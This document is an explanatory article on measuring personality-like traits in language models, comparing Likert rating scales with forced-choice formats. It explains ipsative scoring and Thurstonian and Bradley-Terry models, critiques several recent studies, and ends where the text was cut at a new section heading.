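# Rating scales and forced choice as ways of measuring traits in language models

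## What the two formats ask of a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, differ in how they reply to prompts. For example, one model may bluntly correct a mistaken user where another lets the mistake pass. If that difference shows up in many situations, psychologists would call it a difference in a trait, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way that should hold across situations and vary between respondents. The term implies nothing about inner experience. Psychologists have long measured people's traits with questionnaires, and since about 2022 researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models.

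Researchers mostly measure traits in language models with one of two formats. In a Likert format, the model rates each statement alone on an ordered scale, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a forced-choice format, the model sees two or more statements together and has to pick between them or rank them. The same model can get a different profile from each, so readers who see a model described as "agreeable" need to know which format the researchers used.

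*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives several reasons why people want trait scores for models. Users form expectations about how a given model will treat them. Developers deliberately train a character into their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing the intended character, but these documents don't show whether the training worked. Safety assessors want to anticipate risky or harmful choices. Social scientists use models as stand-ins for human participants. A questionnaire is tempting for all these purposes because it requires only a few hundred short answers per model, rather than thousands of conversations that somebody has to read and judge.

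The resulting score summarises a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, which is less than the trait names suggest. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) interpret their scores as response tendencies under standardised prompts and do not claim that the model has human-like inner dispositions. A separate test is needed to determine whether a score also predicts what the model does in ordinary use.

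### One behaviour, two prompts

Take the statement "I tell people when they are wrong". A Likert prompt for it could read:

> Rate how well the statement below fits you. Use a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate), where 4 is the neutral midpoint. Reply with a single whole number and nothing else.
>
> Statement: I tell people when they are wrong.

A forced-choice prompt sets the same statement beside another one:

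> Which of the two statements below fits you better, and by how much? Use a scale from 1 (left much more accurate) to 7 (right much more accurate), where 4 means no difference. Reply with a single whole number and nothing else.
>
> Left: I tell people when they are wrong.
>
> Right: I keep working until a task is finished.

Both prompts produce a digit from 1 to 7, but a 6 means something different in each. In the rating, it means that the model describes itself as fairly blunt, while in the pair it means that the model puts persistence above bluntness, however blunt it is. A model that rated both statements 6 would presumably answer 4 to the pair, and so would a model that rated both 2. Simple totals of such choices are therefore ipsative, meaning that they show only how one respondent's traits rank against one another.

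Researchers call each unit that gets an answer an item, whether it is a statement, a pair, a larger block or a scenario. Most items in this field come from questionnaires on the Big Five, the most widely used set of human personality traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). According to *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Cattell reduced personality traits to 16 factors in 1946 using factor analysis, which looks for answers that rise and fall together, and Costa and McCrae proposed the five-factor model in 1992. Studies of models repeatedly use two families of questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the IPIP-NEO, which has 300-item and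 120-item versions.

Items also have a direction, known as keying. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, raises the trait score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it. The blunt statement in the sample prompts resembles "Contradict others", which Okada and colleagues count against agreeableness. The statement about finishing tasks would count for conscientiousness.

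The sample pair would make a poor test item, because finishing tasks sounds so much better than correcting people. Okada and colleagues had two language models rate each of their statements for desirability on a 9-point scale. "Contradict others" got 3.2 and "Complete tasks successfully" got 9.0. Their questionnaire therefore pairs "Contradict others" with "Am not interested in abstract ideas", which scored almost the same.

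Forced choice comes in several variants. In the simplest, the respondent picks one statement from a pair. The sample pair above is a graded forced choice, in which the respondent also indicates how strong the preference is. In a ranked block, the respondent puts three or more statements in order. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, built blocks of three statements from the 120-item IPIP-NEO, each from a different trait, and had models rank them from most to least similar to their "nature as an AI". Ranking three statements gives three pairwise comparisons.

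A situational judgement item replaces the general statement with a short scenario and some described courses of action. For the same bluntness it might run:

> A user shares a business plan and wants help with the layout. The revenue forecast contains an arithmetic error. Which reply would you most likely give? (1) Fix the layout. (2) Fix the layout and suggest checking the figures. (3) Fix the layout and point out the error at the end. (4) Point out the error first, then fix the layout.

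*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 60 items in roughly this format, each with four options that rise in about equal steps and are scored from 1 to 4.

### Where the formats come from

Psychologists turned to forced choice because people fake their answers on rating scales. In *New research points to better way to assess noncognitive abilities*, Ciciora (2023) reports the argument of Bo Zhang, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, that almost every job applicant has a motive to exaggerate and knows how to do it, and that a rating scale lets them agree with everything flattering. Even honest people use rating scales differently. Some favour the ends and others stay near the middle whatever the statement, so two quite different people can end up with the same score. Making people choose between two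 equally attractive statements is supposed to help with both problems. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) cites a 1948 article on the method, titled "Forced choice—the new army rating".

The plain version often gives less reliable scores than a rating scale, and people find it harder to answer. Zhang and two co-authors tested the graded version on two samples with more than 4,000 respondents and found it more reliable than plain pairs and easier for respondents. They also recommend including a middle option for "equally like me".

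Researchers gave language models Likert questionnaires before they tried forced choice. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, a review by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), lists several such studies from 2022. Some had to find indirect ways to get answers, because the models of the time could not simply follow an instruction to answer. Caron and Srivastava rewrote the items with a gap for the answer and had BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, complete them. Pellert and colleagues used models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, and took the answer option that fitted the item best. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave questionnaires to GPT-3, a direct predecessor of the chatbots.

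Forced choice arrived about two years later. Li and colleagues present theirs as the first forced-choice test of language models, though *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* had used graded pairs the year before. Researchers borrowed the format because training a model to be helpful and inoffensive may push its answers towards what psychologists call socially desirable responding, as wanting a job does to an applicant's answers.

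### Getting an answer out of a model

A researcher can give a model each questionnaire item in a fresh conversation or all the items in a single conversation. Contreras used a fresh conversation for every item, as did Meyer and colleagues in their main condition, so that no answer could influence the next. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers remain in its context, and it may adjust later answers to fit them. This is closer to how people fill in a questionnaire, but it makes each answer depend on the order of the items. Meyer and colleagues also ran this version as a check.

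A model's score can also depend on how its answer is drawn. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and a program draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives probability 0.55 to the answer "4" and 0.45 to the answer "2". At temperature 0 it answers 4 every time, which hides the near-even split. At temperature 1 its answers average about 3.1 over many runs.

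Researchers handle sampling temperature differently. Meyer and colleagues set it to zero to eliminate sampling noise. Contreras ran each item 30 times at temperature 1 and took the mean. Okada and colleagues kept each provider's default settings. Researchers who can see the token probabilities can compute the average directly, without repeated runs. For the seven models where Contreras could use both methods, the results correlated at .999. Most commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used them where they could and otherwise relied on constrained decoding, which blocks every output except the permitted answers.

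In forced choice, repetition can also reduce the effect of position bias, where a model favours an option because of its position or label. Li and colleagues presented every block of three in all six possible orders and averaged the results. Okada and colleagues randomised which statement of a pair appeared on the left.

Early chat models often declined questions about their opinions or experiences. Wen and colleagues describe how researchers worked around this by demanding a bare number, rewriting the items in the third person or giving the model a role to play. Contreras cites earlier work that found refusal rates near 30% for standard human scales. In Contreras's own data, from March 2026, every model refused fewer than 0.1% of the items, and 99.96% of about 258,000 replies yielded a score. The drop is probably due partly to newer models and partly to a prompt that allows only a number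 in a fixed format.

How researchers handle invalid replies can affect the results. Okada and colleagues resubmitted the identical prompt up to three more times, while Li and colleagues regenerated replies until they got a valid one. Li and colleagues point out that a statement such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training. On a rating scale the model can give the statement the lowest mark, but in a forced-choice block it still has to rank it against two others. A ranking obtained only after several attempts may have little value.

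### Format, content and the object judged

Studies that compare "questionnaires" with "choices" often change more than the response format. It helps to keep three things apart.

The format is the form of the answer, which can be a rating, a pick, a graded preference or a ranking. The content is what the item describes, from an abstract self-description ("I tell people when they are wrong") to a concrete situation (the faulty revenue forecast). A situational judgement item usually has a forced-choice format, but a researcher could instead have the model rate each of the four replies. Whether the statement makes sense for a model is also a matter of content. Meyer and colleagues give "I like to go to parties" as an item that presupposes a body, or at least a will. Contreras wrote items about things that models visibly do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly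 asked for".

The object judged is whoever the answer describes, which may be the model itself, a persona or a user. Meyer and colleagues consider the model in its default state the most relevant case for a deployed system. Okada and colleagues used personas. They opened every prompt with a description of an invented person and told the model to answer as that person would. They had set the Big Five levels of all 50 personas in advance, so they could check the model's answers against known levels, which is rarely possible in this field. However, a good score on this test shows skill at portraying a described character, and the model's own habits may be quite different. When the object is a user, the model's answer is a recommendation. For example, a user might write that her manager has made a mistake in a report and ask whether to tell him. A model could well recommend candour to her but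 not point out her own mistakes.

| Study | Format | Content | Object judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7-point ratings; ranked blocks of three | Abstract self-descriptions | The model "as an AI" |
| Okada and colleagues | 7-point ratings; graded pairs | Abstract self-descriptions | 50 invented personas |
| Meyer and colleagues | Ratings; choices between options | Self-descriptions; gambles | The model in its default state |
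| Contreras | 5-point ratings; choice among four replies | Statements about model behaviour; scenarios | The model itself |

In Contreras's study, ratings of statements and responses to scenarios that targeted the same tendencies put the 25 models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −.07). The scenarios differed from the statements in both format and content, so the result cannot show which of the two made the difference.

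*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), a study of how people manage their feelings at work, offers a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios. It first chose one of three strategies and then, in a second run, rated its likelihood of adopting each on a scale from 1 to 5. Only the format changed, and every significant correlation between a character's traits and its strategies kept its direction. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from only one model playing characters.

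Okada and colleagues used the same 60 statements and the same personas in both formats, but the Likert version collected 60 ratings, while the forced-choice version collected only 30 answers because it presented the statements in pairs. They acknowledge that the additional answers may have given the Likert version an advantage in recovering the personas' true profiles.

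## How answers become trait scores

### Averaging ratings and counting choices

To score a Likert questionnaire, a researcher first reverses the answers to the reverse-keyed items, then averages all the answers for each trait. On a 7-point scale, reversing an answer means subtracting it from 8. Suppose a model answers 6 to "I worry about things" and 3 to "I keep my cool", which is reverse-keyed for neuroticism. The 3 becomes a 5, so the neuroticism score from these two items is 5.5.

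Adding up ratings is only right if the steps of the scale are equally wide and every respondent reads the labels in the same way. In the 2010 doctoral thesis *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data*, Brown notes that researchers rarely test the second assumption. More elaborate models estimate the width of the steps instead of assuming they are equal. For ratings, this makes little difference. In one of Brown's samples, plain sums and modelled scores correlated between .93 and .99. Both methods produce a level for each trait that doesn't depend on the respondent's other traits.

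Forced choices are scored differently from ratings. For example, two models might rate themselves on agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, with Model A averaging 6, 5 and 6 and Model B averaging 3, 2 and 3. Both models would then get ten pairs of statements for each combination of two traits. They would always pick the statement for the trait they rated higher, and split their picks evenly when the ratings were tied.

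| | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, average rating | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Model B, average rating | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Model A, pairs won | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Model B, pairs won | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

The two models' ratings are far apart, but their counts are identical. Graded answers would not separate the models either, because agreeableness exceeds extraversion by exactly one point in both.

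The counts are ipsative because they add up to the same total for every respondent. So do scores based on ranks. If the top statement in a block of four earns 3 points and the others earn 2, 1 and 0, the block's total is always 6, however the respondent ranks the statements. Okada and colleagues object that existing forced-choice tests of language models often rely on simple scoring of this kind. Li and colleagues, for example, computed rank scores from blocks of three.

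A fixed total also forces the traits to correlate negatively. If everyone has the same total, the total has zero variance. But the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so the covariances have to be negative enough to cancel the variances. With $d$ traits of equal variance, the average correlation between them is exactly

$$\bar{r} = -\frac{1}{d-1}$$

When choices are counted, the average correlation between traits is −1 for two traits, −.25 for five and −.07 for sixteen. This correlation comes from the scoring and would be the same for any group of respondents. In Brown's data, 610 people both rated and chose among the same statements about 16 work-related traits. The average correlation between traits was .22 in the ratings and −.07 in the counted choices. A researcher who counted choices on a Big Five test of language models could easily report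 that agreeable models tend to be less conscientious, even though the scoring had produced most of that pattern.

These scores can also mislead in comparisons between models. If Model A chooses the agreeable statement in 15 pairs and Model C does so in 12, Model C may still be the more agreeable of the two. It may have chosen fewer agreeable statements because it is even more conscientious than it is agreeable.

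### Choices as differences in utility

Brown blames these problems on the traditional scoring and not on forced choice itself. The alternative she proposes goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that each option in a comparison has a utility for the person choosing, and that the person takes the option whose utility is higher at that moment. For a personality statement, the utility is how well the statement fits the respondent. The Thurstonian item response model makes this utility depend on a trait:

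$$u_i = m_i + \lambda_i \theta_a + e_i$$

Here $\theta_a$ is the respondent's level on trait $a$, measured in standard deviations from the average respondent. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the link between statement $i$ and the trait. It is positive for a forward-keyed statement and negative for a reverse-keyed one. The term $m_i$ is the statement's general appeal, and $e_i$ is a random part with variance $\psi_i^2$. A respondent prefers statement $i$, which measures trait $a$, to statement $k$, which measures trait $b$, whenever $u_i$ is larger than $u_k$. The probability of that is

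$$P(i \text{ over } k) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_i - m_k + \lambda_i\theta_a - \lambda_k\theta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2 + \psi_k^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal curve, turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

The researcher estimates the loadings and other item parameters from many respondents. A program then searches for the trait levels that best explain each respondent's whole set of choices, given how common different profiles are in the population. The model treats a ranked block as separate pairs, so a block of four items becomes six pairs. For graded answers, Okada and colleagues use a version with six thresholds, which divide the difference in utility into seven ranges, one for each possible answer. They score the ratings with a related model so that any difference between the formats is less likely to come from the scoring.

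Whether this recovers the level of a trait depends on the pairs. If both of a respondent's traits rise by the same amount $c$, the numerator of the formula changes by $c(\lambda_i - \lambda_k)$. When the two loadings are equal, this change is zero and the probability of the choice stays the same.

To put numbers on this, let one model stand at 1.0 on agreeableness and 0.5 on extraversion, and let another stand 1.5 lower on both, at −0.5 and −1.0. Assume that all statements have the same general appeal and that trait and random part together give each utility a variance of 1. The models then pick the agreeableness statement with these probabilities:

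| Loadings (agreeableness, extraversion) | Higher model | Lower model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8, both forward-keyed | 68% | 68% |
| 0.9 and 0.5, both forward-keyed | 75% | 52% |
| 0.8 and −0.8, extraversion statement reverse-keyed | 92% | 8% |

The equally loaded pair cannot separate the models no matter how often they answer it, while the pair with unequal loadings separates them somewhat. The mixed-keyed pair, which sets a forward-keyed statement against a reverse-keyed one, separates them almost completely because the choice depends on the sum of the two traits. Researchers can calculate the level of each trait from a questionnaire that measures both sums and differences.

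The same subtraction gives forced choice its main advantage. A respondent who tends to agree with everything adds roughly the same amount to the utility of every statement, and Brown shows that this amount drops out of the difference. A tendency to exaggerate doesn't affect the choice either, because it multiplies all utilities by the same positive factor. Mixed-keyed pairs are valuable because they keep this protection. Indiscriminate agreement raises the utility of both statements and still cancels, whereas a real rise in both traits raises one utility and lowers the other.

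Brown simulated 1,000 respondents with known trait levels to measure how much the keying matters. In a questionnaire with two uncorrelated traits and 12 pairs, all forward-keyed, the reliability of the scores (here the squared correlation between estimated and true levels) was about .39. Reversing some of the statements so that two thirds of the pairs were mixed raised it to about .75. Doubling the number of pairs raised the mixed questionnaire's reliability to .84 but left the forward-keyed one's close to .4. When the two traits correlated at .5, the short forward-keyed questionnaire was nearly useless, with reliabilities of .17 and .11.

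The format works better with five traits. With 60 statements in pairs, reliabilities were .65 to .70 when all the statements were forward-keyed and .77 to .81 when keying was mixed. Putting the same statements into blocks of four raised reliability to almost .9 with mixed keying. With forward keying, reliability stopped improving at about .75, even though the same statements yield 50% more comparisons in blocks of four than in blocks of three.

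Measuring more traits helps if the traits are only weakly related, because few people are then high on all of them. Brown cites a calculation that with 30 or more independent traits, fewer than one person in 100 million would be above average on all of them or below average on all of them. When everyone's profile has nearly the same average, losing that average removes little information. This is doubtful for language models. Developers train their models to be helpful, careful and even-tempered at once, so models may well differ in how favourably they describe themselves on all traits, and forward-keyed pairs miss this difference.

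### What mixed keying costs

Including many mixed-keyed pairs is the obvious remedy, but these pairs are the hardest to match for desirability. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, give "I am hardworking" and "I often come to work late" as typical forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. A job applicant who sees the two together knows which one to pick. The wish to look good affects the two statements unequally, so it doesn't cancel out as indiscriminate agreement does.

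A pair of statements can register a general lean towards a good profile only if one statement is desirable and the other isn't, or if their loadings differ in size. Mixed keying alone isn't enough, because neuroticism's forward-keyed statements are undesirable. For example, "I worry about things" could be paired with "I leave my work unfinished", a reverse-keyed statement for conscientiousness. This pair is mixed-keyed, but both statements are undesirable. If a model becomes less neurotic and more conscientious by the same amount, and the loadings are equal in size, both statements lose the same utility and the choice doesn't change. The reason is easier to see if neuroticism is renamed "emotional stability", since both statements are then reverse-keyed.

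Unequal loadings are therefore the gentler option. *Contributions to constructing forced-choice questionnaires using the Thurstonian IRT model* states more generally that test builders have to consider the size of the loadings as well as their direction and the desirability of the statements. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that test builders have usually kept only statements with moderate to high loadings, so the loadings of two statements with the same keying rarely differ much.

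Li, Zhang and colleagues think a forced-choice test can strike a workable compromise between accuracy and resistance to faking, although some researchers have concluded that it cannot have both. They cite a 2022 simulation by Lee and colleagues in which making 20% of the blocks mixed was enough for reliable scores, as long as the statements were good indicators of their traits. Going beyond 60% brought hardly any further gain. Li, Zhang and colleagues then built four forced-choice questionnaires from one pool of statements, with different amounts of mixing and matching, and gave them to people. All four were about equally reliable. The versions with stricter matching were harder to fake, and the versions with more mixed blocks agreed better with ratings of the same traits.

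That compromise is for people, and the same 20% may not be enough for language models. Okada and colleagues put desirability first and balanced keying second when they built their 30 pairs. This was workable because their personas had varied profiles modelled on those of real people. Comparing several models in their default state would be a harder test of the same questionnaire.

### Ranking many attributes within one model

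Sometimes the aim is to find out what a single model puts first among many attributes, for example whether it ranks honesty above warmth. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each attribute one score, $z$, and sets the probability that attribute $i$ beats attribute $j$ to

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

Two attributes with equal scores each win half of their comparisons with each other. An attribute that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. A program picks the scores that make the observed results most probable. This method doesn't estimate loadings or underlying traits, so one respondent is enough if it answers enough comparisons. However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of attributes. The 32 attributes in a comparison study discussed below, under order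 effects, form 496 pairs.

Bradley-Terry scores don't measure level either. Adding the same constant to every $z$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so every probability stays the same. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention, for instance by setting the average score to 0. Win rates have the same limitation. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so if all attributes take part in equally many comparisons, their average win rate is always one half. In the example with three traits, both models had win rates of 75%, 0% and 75%. If honesty wins 80% of its comparisons for one model, that model ranks honesty high among the attributes on that list. A second model with a 60% win rate for honesty may be just as honest and rank something else higher, and a different list could change both figures.

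Comparisons can still give a finer order than ratings do. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this by having open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families judge texts, such as how negative campaign advertisements were. When the models rated texts from 1 to 9, their answers bunched on a few numbers, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. Bradley-Terry scores from paired comparisons measured the texts better than these ratings. But when the researchers averaged the numbers on the scale, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, the ratings did as well as the comparisons or better. Much of the advantage of comparisons may therefore come from getting more information from the model than a single digit holds. The models were judging texts rather than themselves, so the result may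 not apply to self-descriptions.

### Who counts as a respondent

The Thurstonian model needs many respondents because a loading describes how choices change as the trait varies between respondents. Brown's simulated questionnaire with five traits and 30 pairs has 100 unknowns: 60 loadings, 30 thresholds and 10 correlations between traits. She estimated them from 1,000 simulated people, and her real samples had between 430 and 610 people. Running one language model a thousand times can't replace many respondents, because the runs differ only by the randomness of sampling and the trait varies little or not at all between them.

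One solution is to treat each model as one respondent. Contreras's 25 models are a large sample for this field but a very small one by Brown's standards. Models from the same developer probably also resemble one another more than unrelated people do, which would make the effective sample size even smaller.

Okada and colleagues use their 50 personas in this role for each model, and the preset trait levels provide the variation. The statistical model therefore captures how answers change when a language model portrays a more or less agreeable character. This doesn't show whether the same loadings describe differences between models that aren't playing a character, but Okada and colleagues don't need to know that for their purpose.

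A researcher could also borrow item parameters from earlier data. In *From Likert to Forced Choice*, Fu, Kyllonen and Tan (2024) note that users of forced-choice questionnaires commonly assume that a statement keeps its parameters when it moves from a rating scale into a block, or between blocks. They designed a study to check this assumption in personality tests. Using parameters estimated from people to score language models would require a much stronger assumption.

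### Whether the two formats agree in people

In *A comparison of the psychometric properties of the forced choice and Likert scale versions*, Joubert, Inceoglu and colleagues (2015) had 349 training delegates complete two versions of a questionnaire, a forced-choice version scored with an item response model and a version with 5-point ratings. They report that the results largely supported the equivalence of the two, both in precision and in how the scores related to one another. The conditions favored equivalence, because trainees have little to gain from a flattering profile. The test company SHL, which owns the article's copyright, also employed Brown and supported her doctorate.

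Brown wrote a Big Five questionnaire of 60 statements in blocks of three, with four reverse-keyed statements for each trait, and gave it to 438 volunteers in Britain and 430 students in Barcelona. They rated the three statements in a block and immediately afterwards chose the most and the least fitting one. In the British sample, the correlations between scores from the two formats ranged from .69 for agreeableness to .82 for extraversion. Measurement error lowers these correlations, because neither set of scores is perfectly reliable, and the forced-choice scores were less reliable by about .1. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, a rough correction for this error, brings all five to about 1. Apart from measurement error, the two formats apparently ordered these people in the same way. However, rating the statements moments before choosing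 among them must have increased the agreement, so the true agreement is probably a little lower.

The work questionnaire, answered by 610 people, is a less favourable case. All its statements were forward-keyed, and about half the respondents were job applicants. The median correlation with the ratings over the 16 traits was .66 for Thurstonian scores and .68 for plain counts. Thurstonian scoring therefore brought the order of respondents on any single trait no closer to their order in the ratings than plain counts did.

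The Thurstonian model did raise the average correlation between traits from −.07 to .21, close to the .26 that Brown got when she scored the ratings with a comparable model. It also partly restored differences in people's overall level. The average of a person's 16 standardised scores, which counting had fixed at almost exactly zero for everyone, now varied with a standard deviation of .37, compared with .56 in the ratings. For one respondent who had rated himself or herself far below average on most traits, counting gave a profile with the right shape but centred around zero, while the Thurstonian profile was lower and closer to the ratings.

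When the two formats disagree, the choices are sometimes more informative. Another of Brown's respondents, a job applicant, mostly ticked the middle of the rating scale, so his profile was flat and uninformative. When he had to choose between statements, he consistently preferred those about analysis, original ideas and ambitious targets. Brown also found more profiles with a high overall level in the ratings than in the choices, and she suspects that some people overrated themselves. She had no outside measure of these people's behaviour, so her data cannot show which level was closer to the truth.

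## How the profile changes with the format

In Brown's British sample, ratings and choices put people in nearly the same order after correcting for measurement error. This is less clear for language models. In the most direct test on models describing themselves, Li and colleagues gave the same six models the same statements in both formats.

### One set of statements, rated and ranked

The statements came from the 120-item IPIP-NEO, which has 24 for each Big Five trait. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which have newer successors. In the rating version, each model saw one statement at a time and rated how similar the statement was to its "nature as an AI language model", from 1 ("Not at all similar") to 7 ("Completely aligned"). The researchers ran this version ten times,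 with the statements in random order.

For the ranking version, Li and colleagues grouped the statements into blocks of three, matched for desirability. A ranking depends on which statements share a block, so they built five sets of blocks and gave each statement new partners in every set. With all six orders of each block, this works out to 1,200 prompts per model, the same number as in the rating version.

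The top statement in a block earned 1 point, the middle one 0 and the bottom one −1, with the signs flipped for reverse-keyed statements. The final scores are averages over the six orders and the five sets.

The profile had the same broad shape in both formats, with conscientiousness and agreeableness high, openness in the middle, and extraversion and neuroticism low. The distances between the traits changed, though. Conscientiousness was only slightly ahead of agreeableness on ratings, but clearly ahead for most models on rankings. Extraversion was low to moderate on ratings and much lower on rankings.

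A ranking can turn a small preference into a large gap. Suppose a model's ratings average 6.2 for conscientious statements and 6.0 for agreeable ones. The two traits look nearly equal, but if the model slightly prefers the conscientious statement in every pair, it will rank that statement higher every time. The gap in the rankings shows how consistently the model prefers one trait to the other, but is a poor measure of how strong that preference is.

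Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice better captures differences between models, but their own example seems to show the opposite. GPT-3.5-turbo stood apart from the other models on ratings, but its ranking scores were closer to theirs. The rankings did separate the traits within each model more clearly than the ratings did.

It's hard to say whether that convergence is an improvement. GPT-3.5-turbo may have used the rating scale differently, in which case the rankings removed an error. It may also have differed in its overall level, which simple rank scores mostly lose. The problem doesn't arise when models judge the same texts, because disagreement between them is then error. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), several models judged 10,000 texts for each value in its list. Scores based on rankings varied less between models than direct ratings from −10 to 10, and agreed better with human annotations.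 When models describe themselves, some of the disagreement is what the researcher wants to measure.

### Two consistency indices that measure different things

Li and colleagues also report that the models answered more consistently in the forced-choice version. They support this with a different index for each format.

The rating index checks whether a model treats opposite statements as opposites. For each trait, it compares the average of the forward-keyed statements, $\bar{x}_f$, with the average of the reverse-keyed ones after reversal, $\bar{x}_r$:

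$$C_{\text{rating}} = 1 - \frac{|\bar{x}_f - \bar{x}_r|}{7}$$

The reported figure is the average over the five traits. The ranking index checks whether a model ranks the same statements in the same way when their printed order changes. For two statements in a block, let $a$ be the number of the six orders in which the model puts the first above the second. Then

$$C_{\text{ranking}} = \frac{\max(a,\ 6-a)}{6}$$

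averaged over all pairs. The table gives the published values and, in the last column, the gap in scale points that each rating index implies. The last three rows are calculations for artificial respondents.

| Respondent | Ranking index | Rating index | Implied gap in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .824 | .333 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | .784 | .853 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | .858 | .777 | 1.6 |
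| GPT-4o | .923 | .733 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .901 | .668 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .928 | .701 | 2.1 |
| Answers at random | about .66 | about .97 | 0.2 |
| Always ranks in printed order | .50 | – | – |
| Always answers 4 | – | 1.00 | 0 |

The two columns can't be compared, although five of the six models, all but GLM-4-9B, have a higher ranking index than rating index. A respondent that answers at random gets about .97 on the rating index, better than every real model, because random answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements both average about 4. The same respondent gets about .66 on the ranking index. The indexes also have different lower limits, .50 for ranking and .14 for rating.

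On average, GPT-4o ranked a pair of statements in the same order in about 5.5 of the six presentations. GLM-4-9B did so in 4.7, not far above the 3.9 expected from random ranking. On ratings, Llama-3.1-8B had an average gap of 4.7 points out of a possible 6, which can only happen if a model rates forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements near the same end of the scale.

However, a gap can appear even when the answers are reasonable. A model could reasonably answer 1 both to "I love parties" and to "I avoid crowds", because it does neither. The forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements also cover different parts of a trait. In the IPIP-NEO, all the statements about cooperation, modesty and morality are reverse-keyed, while three of the four about trust are forward-keyed. A model that describes itself as moral but distrustful would therefore show a gap on agreeableness without contradicting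 itself.

A fair comparison would use the same test for both formats. It could repeat each rating under small changes to the prompt and count how often the answer stays the same, or compute trait scores separately from the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements in the rankings. Li and colleagues report neither, so their indices don't show that forced choice is more consistent.

### What the temperature claim rests on

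Li and colleagues say in the abstract of the same paper that forced choice is less influenced by sampling temperature than ratings are. But they varied the temperature only for the rankings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They collected all their ratings at 0, so they could not compare how temperature affects the two formats.

The rankings weren't stable in every model either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed. Above a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B became less consistent, and the trait scores of GLM-4-9B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o shifted noticeably. GPT-4o, for instance, became more agreeable and open. Most models kept their traits in the same order, a weaker result than the abstract suggests.

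### Whether the lower extraversion score is truer

Li and colleagues argue that the lower extraversion score describes the models more accurately. They reason that language models have no need for parties or friendships, so a moderate score on ratings probably reflects social pressure learned from the training text. This is possible, but the drop has simpler explanations.

First, a ranking records only the order of the statements. Suppose a model rates conscientious and agreeable statements 6 and extraverted ones 4. On the rating scale, that is moderate extraversion. In a block with one forward-keyed statement of each kind, the extraverted statement always comes last and gets the lowest possible score, as it would if the model had rated it 5. The ranking prompt adds to the confusion by labeling the third rank "Not similar to me at all", even though the model has to put a statement there when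 all three fit.

Matching the statements for desirability pushes extraversion down further. Desirable statements are mostly forward-keyed, except for neuroticism, where they are reverse-keyed. If every block contained only desirable or only undesirable statements, the scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness would add up exactly to the score for neuroticism. A model with +5 on conscientiousness, +2 on agreeableness and −6 on neuroticism would then need a combined −13 on openness and extraversion. This holds only approximately here, because Li and colleagues allowed a difference of up to two points on a ten-point desirability scale. Still, a model that puts calm, diligent and kind statements first has to lose points on extraversion or openness.

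The moderate ratings may also come from the wording of the scale, without any bias toward sociable answers. The rating prompt labels the midpoint "Neutral or not relevant", so a model that treats statements about parties as irrelevant to an AI would answer 4, and the scoring would count this as average extraversion.

Besides sociability, extraversion in this questionnaire includes friendliness, cheerfulness and assertiveness, which users can observe in a chatbot's replies. The fact that models have no social life therefore doesn't show which score is more accurate. Researchers would have to compare both scores with such observations to find out.

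### Agreement across 50 characters

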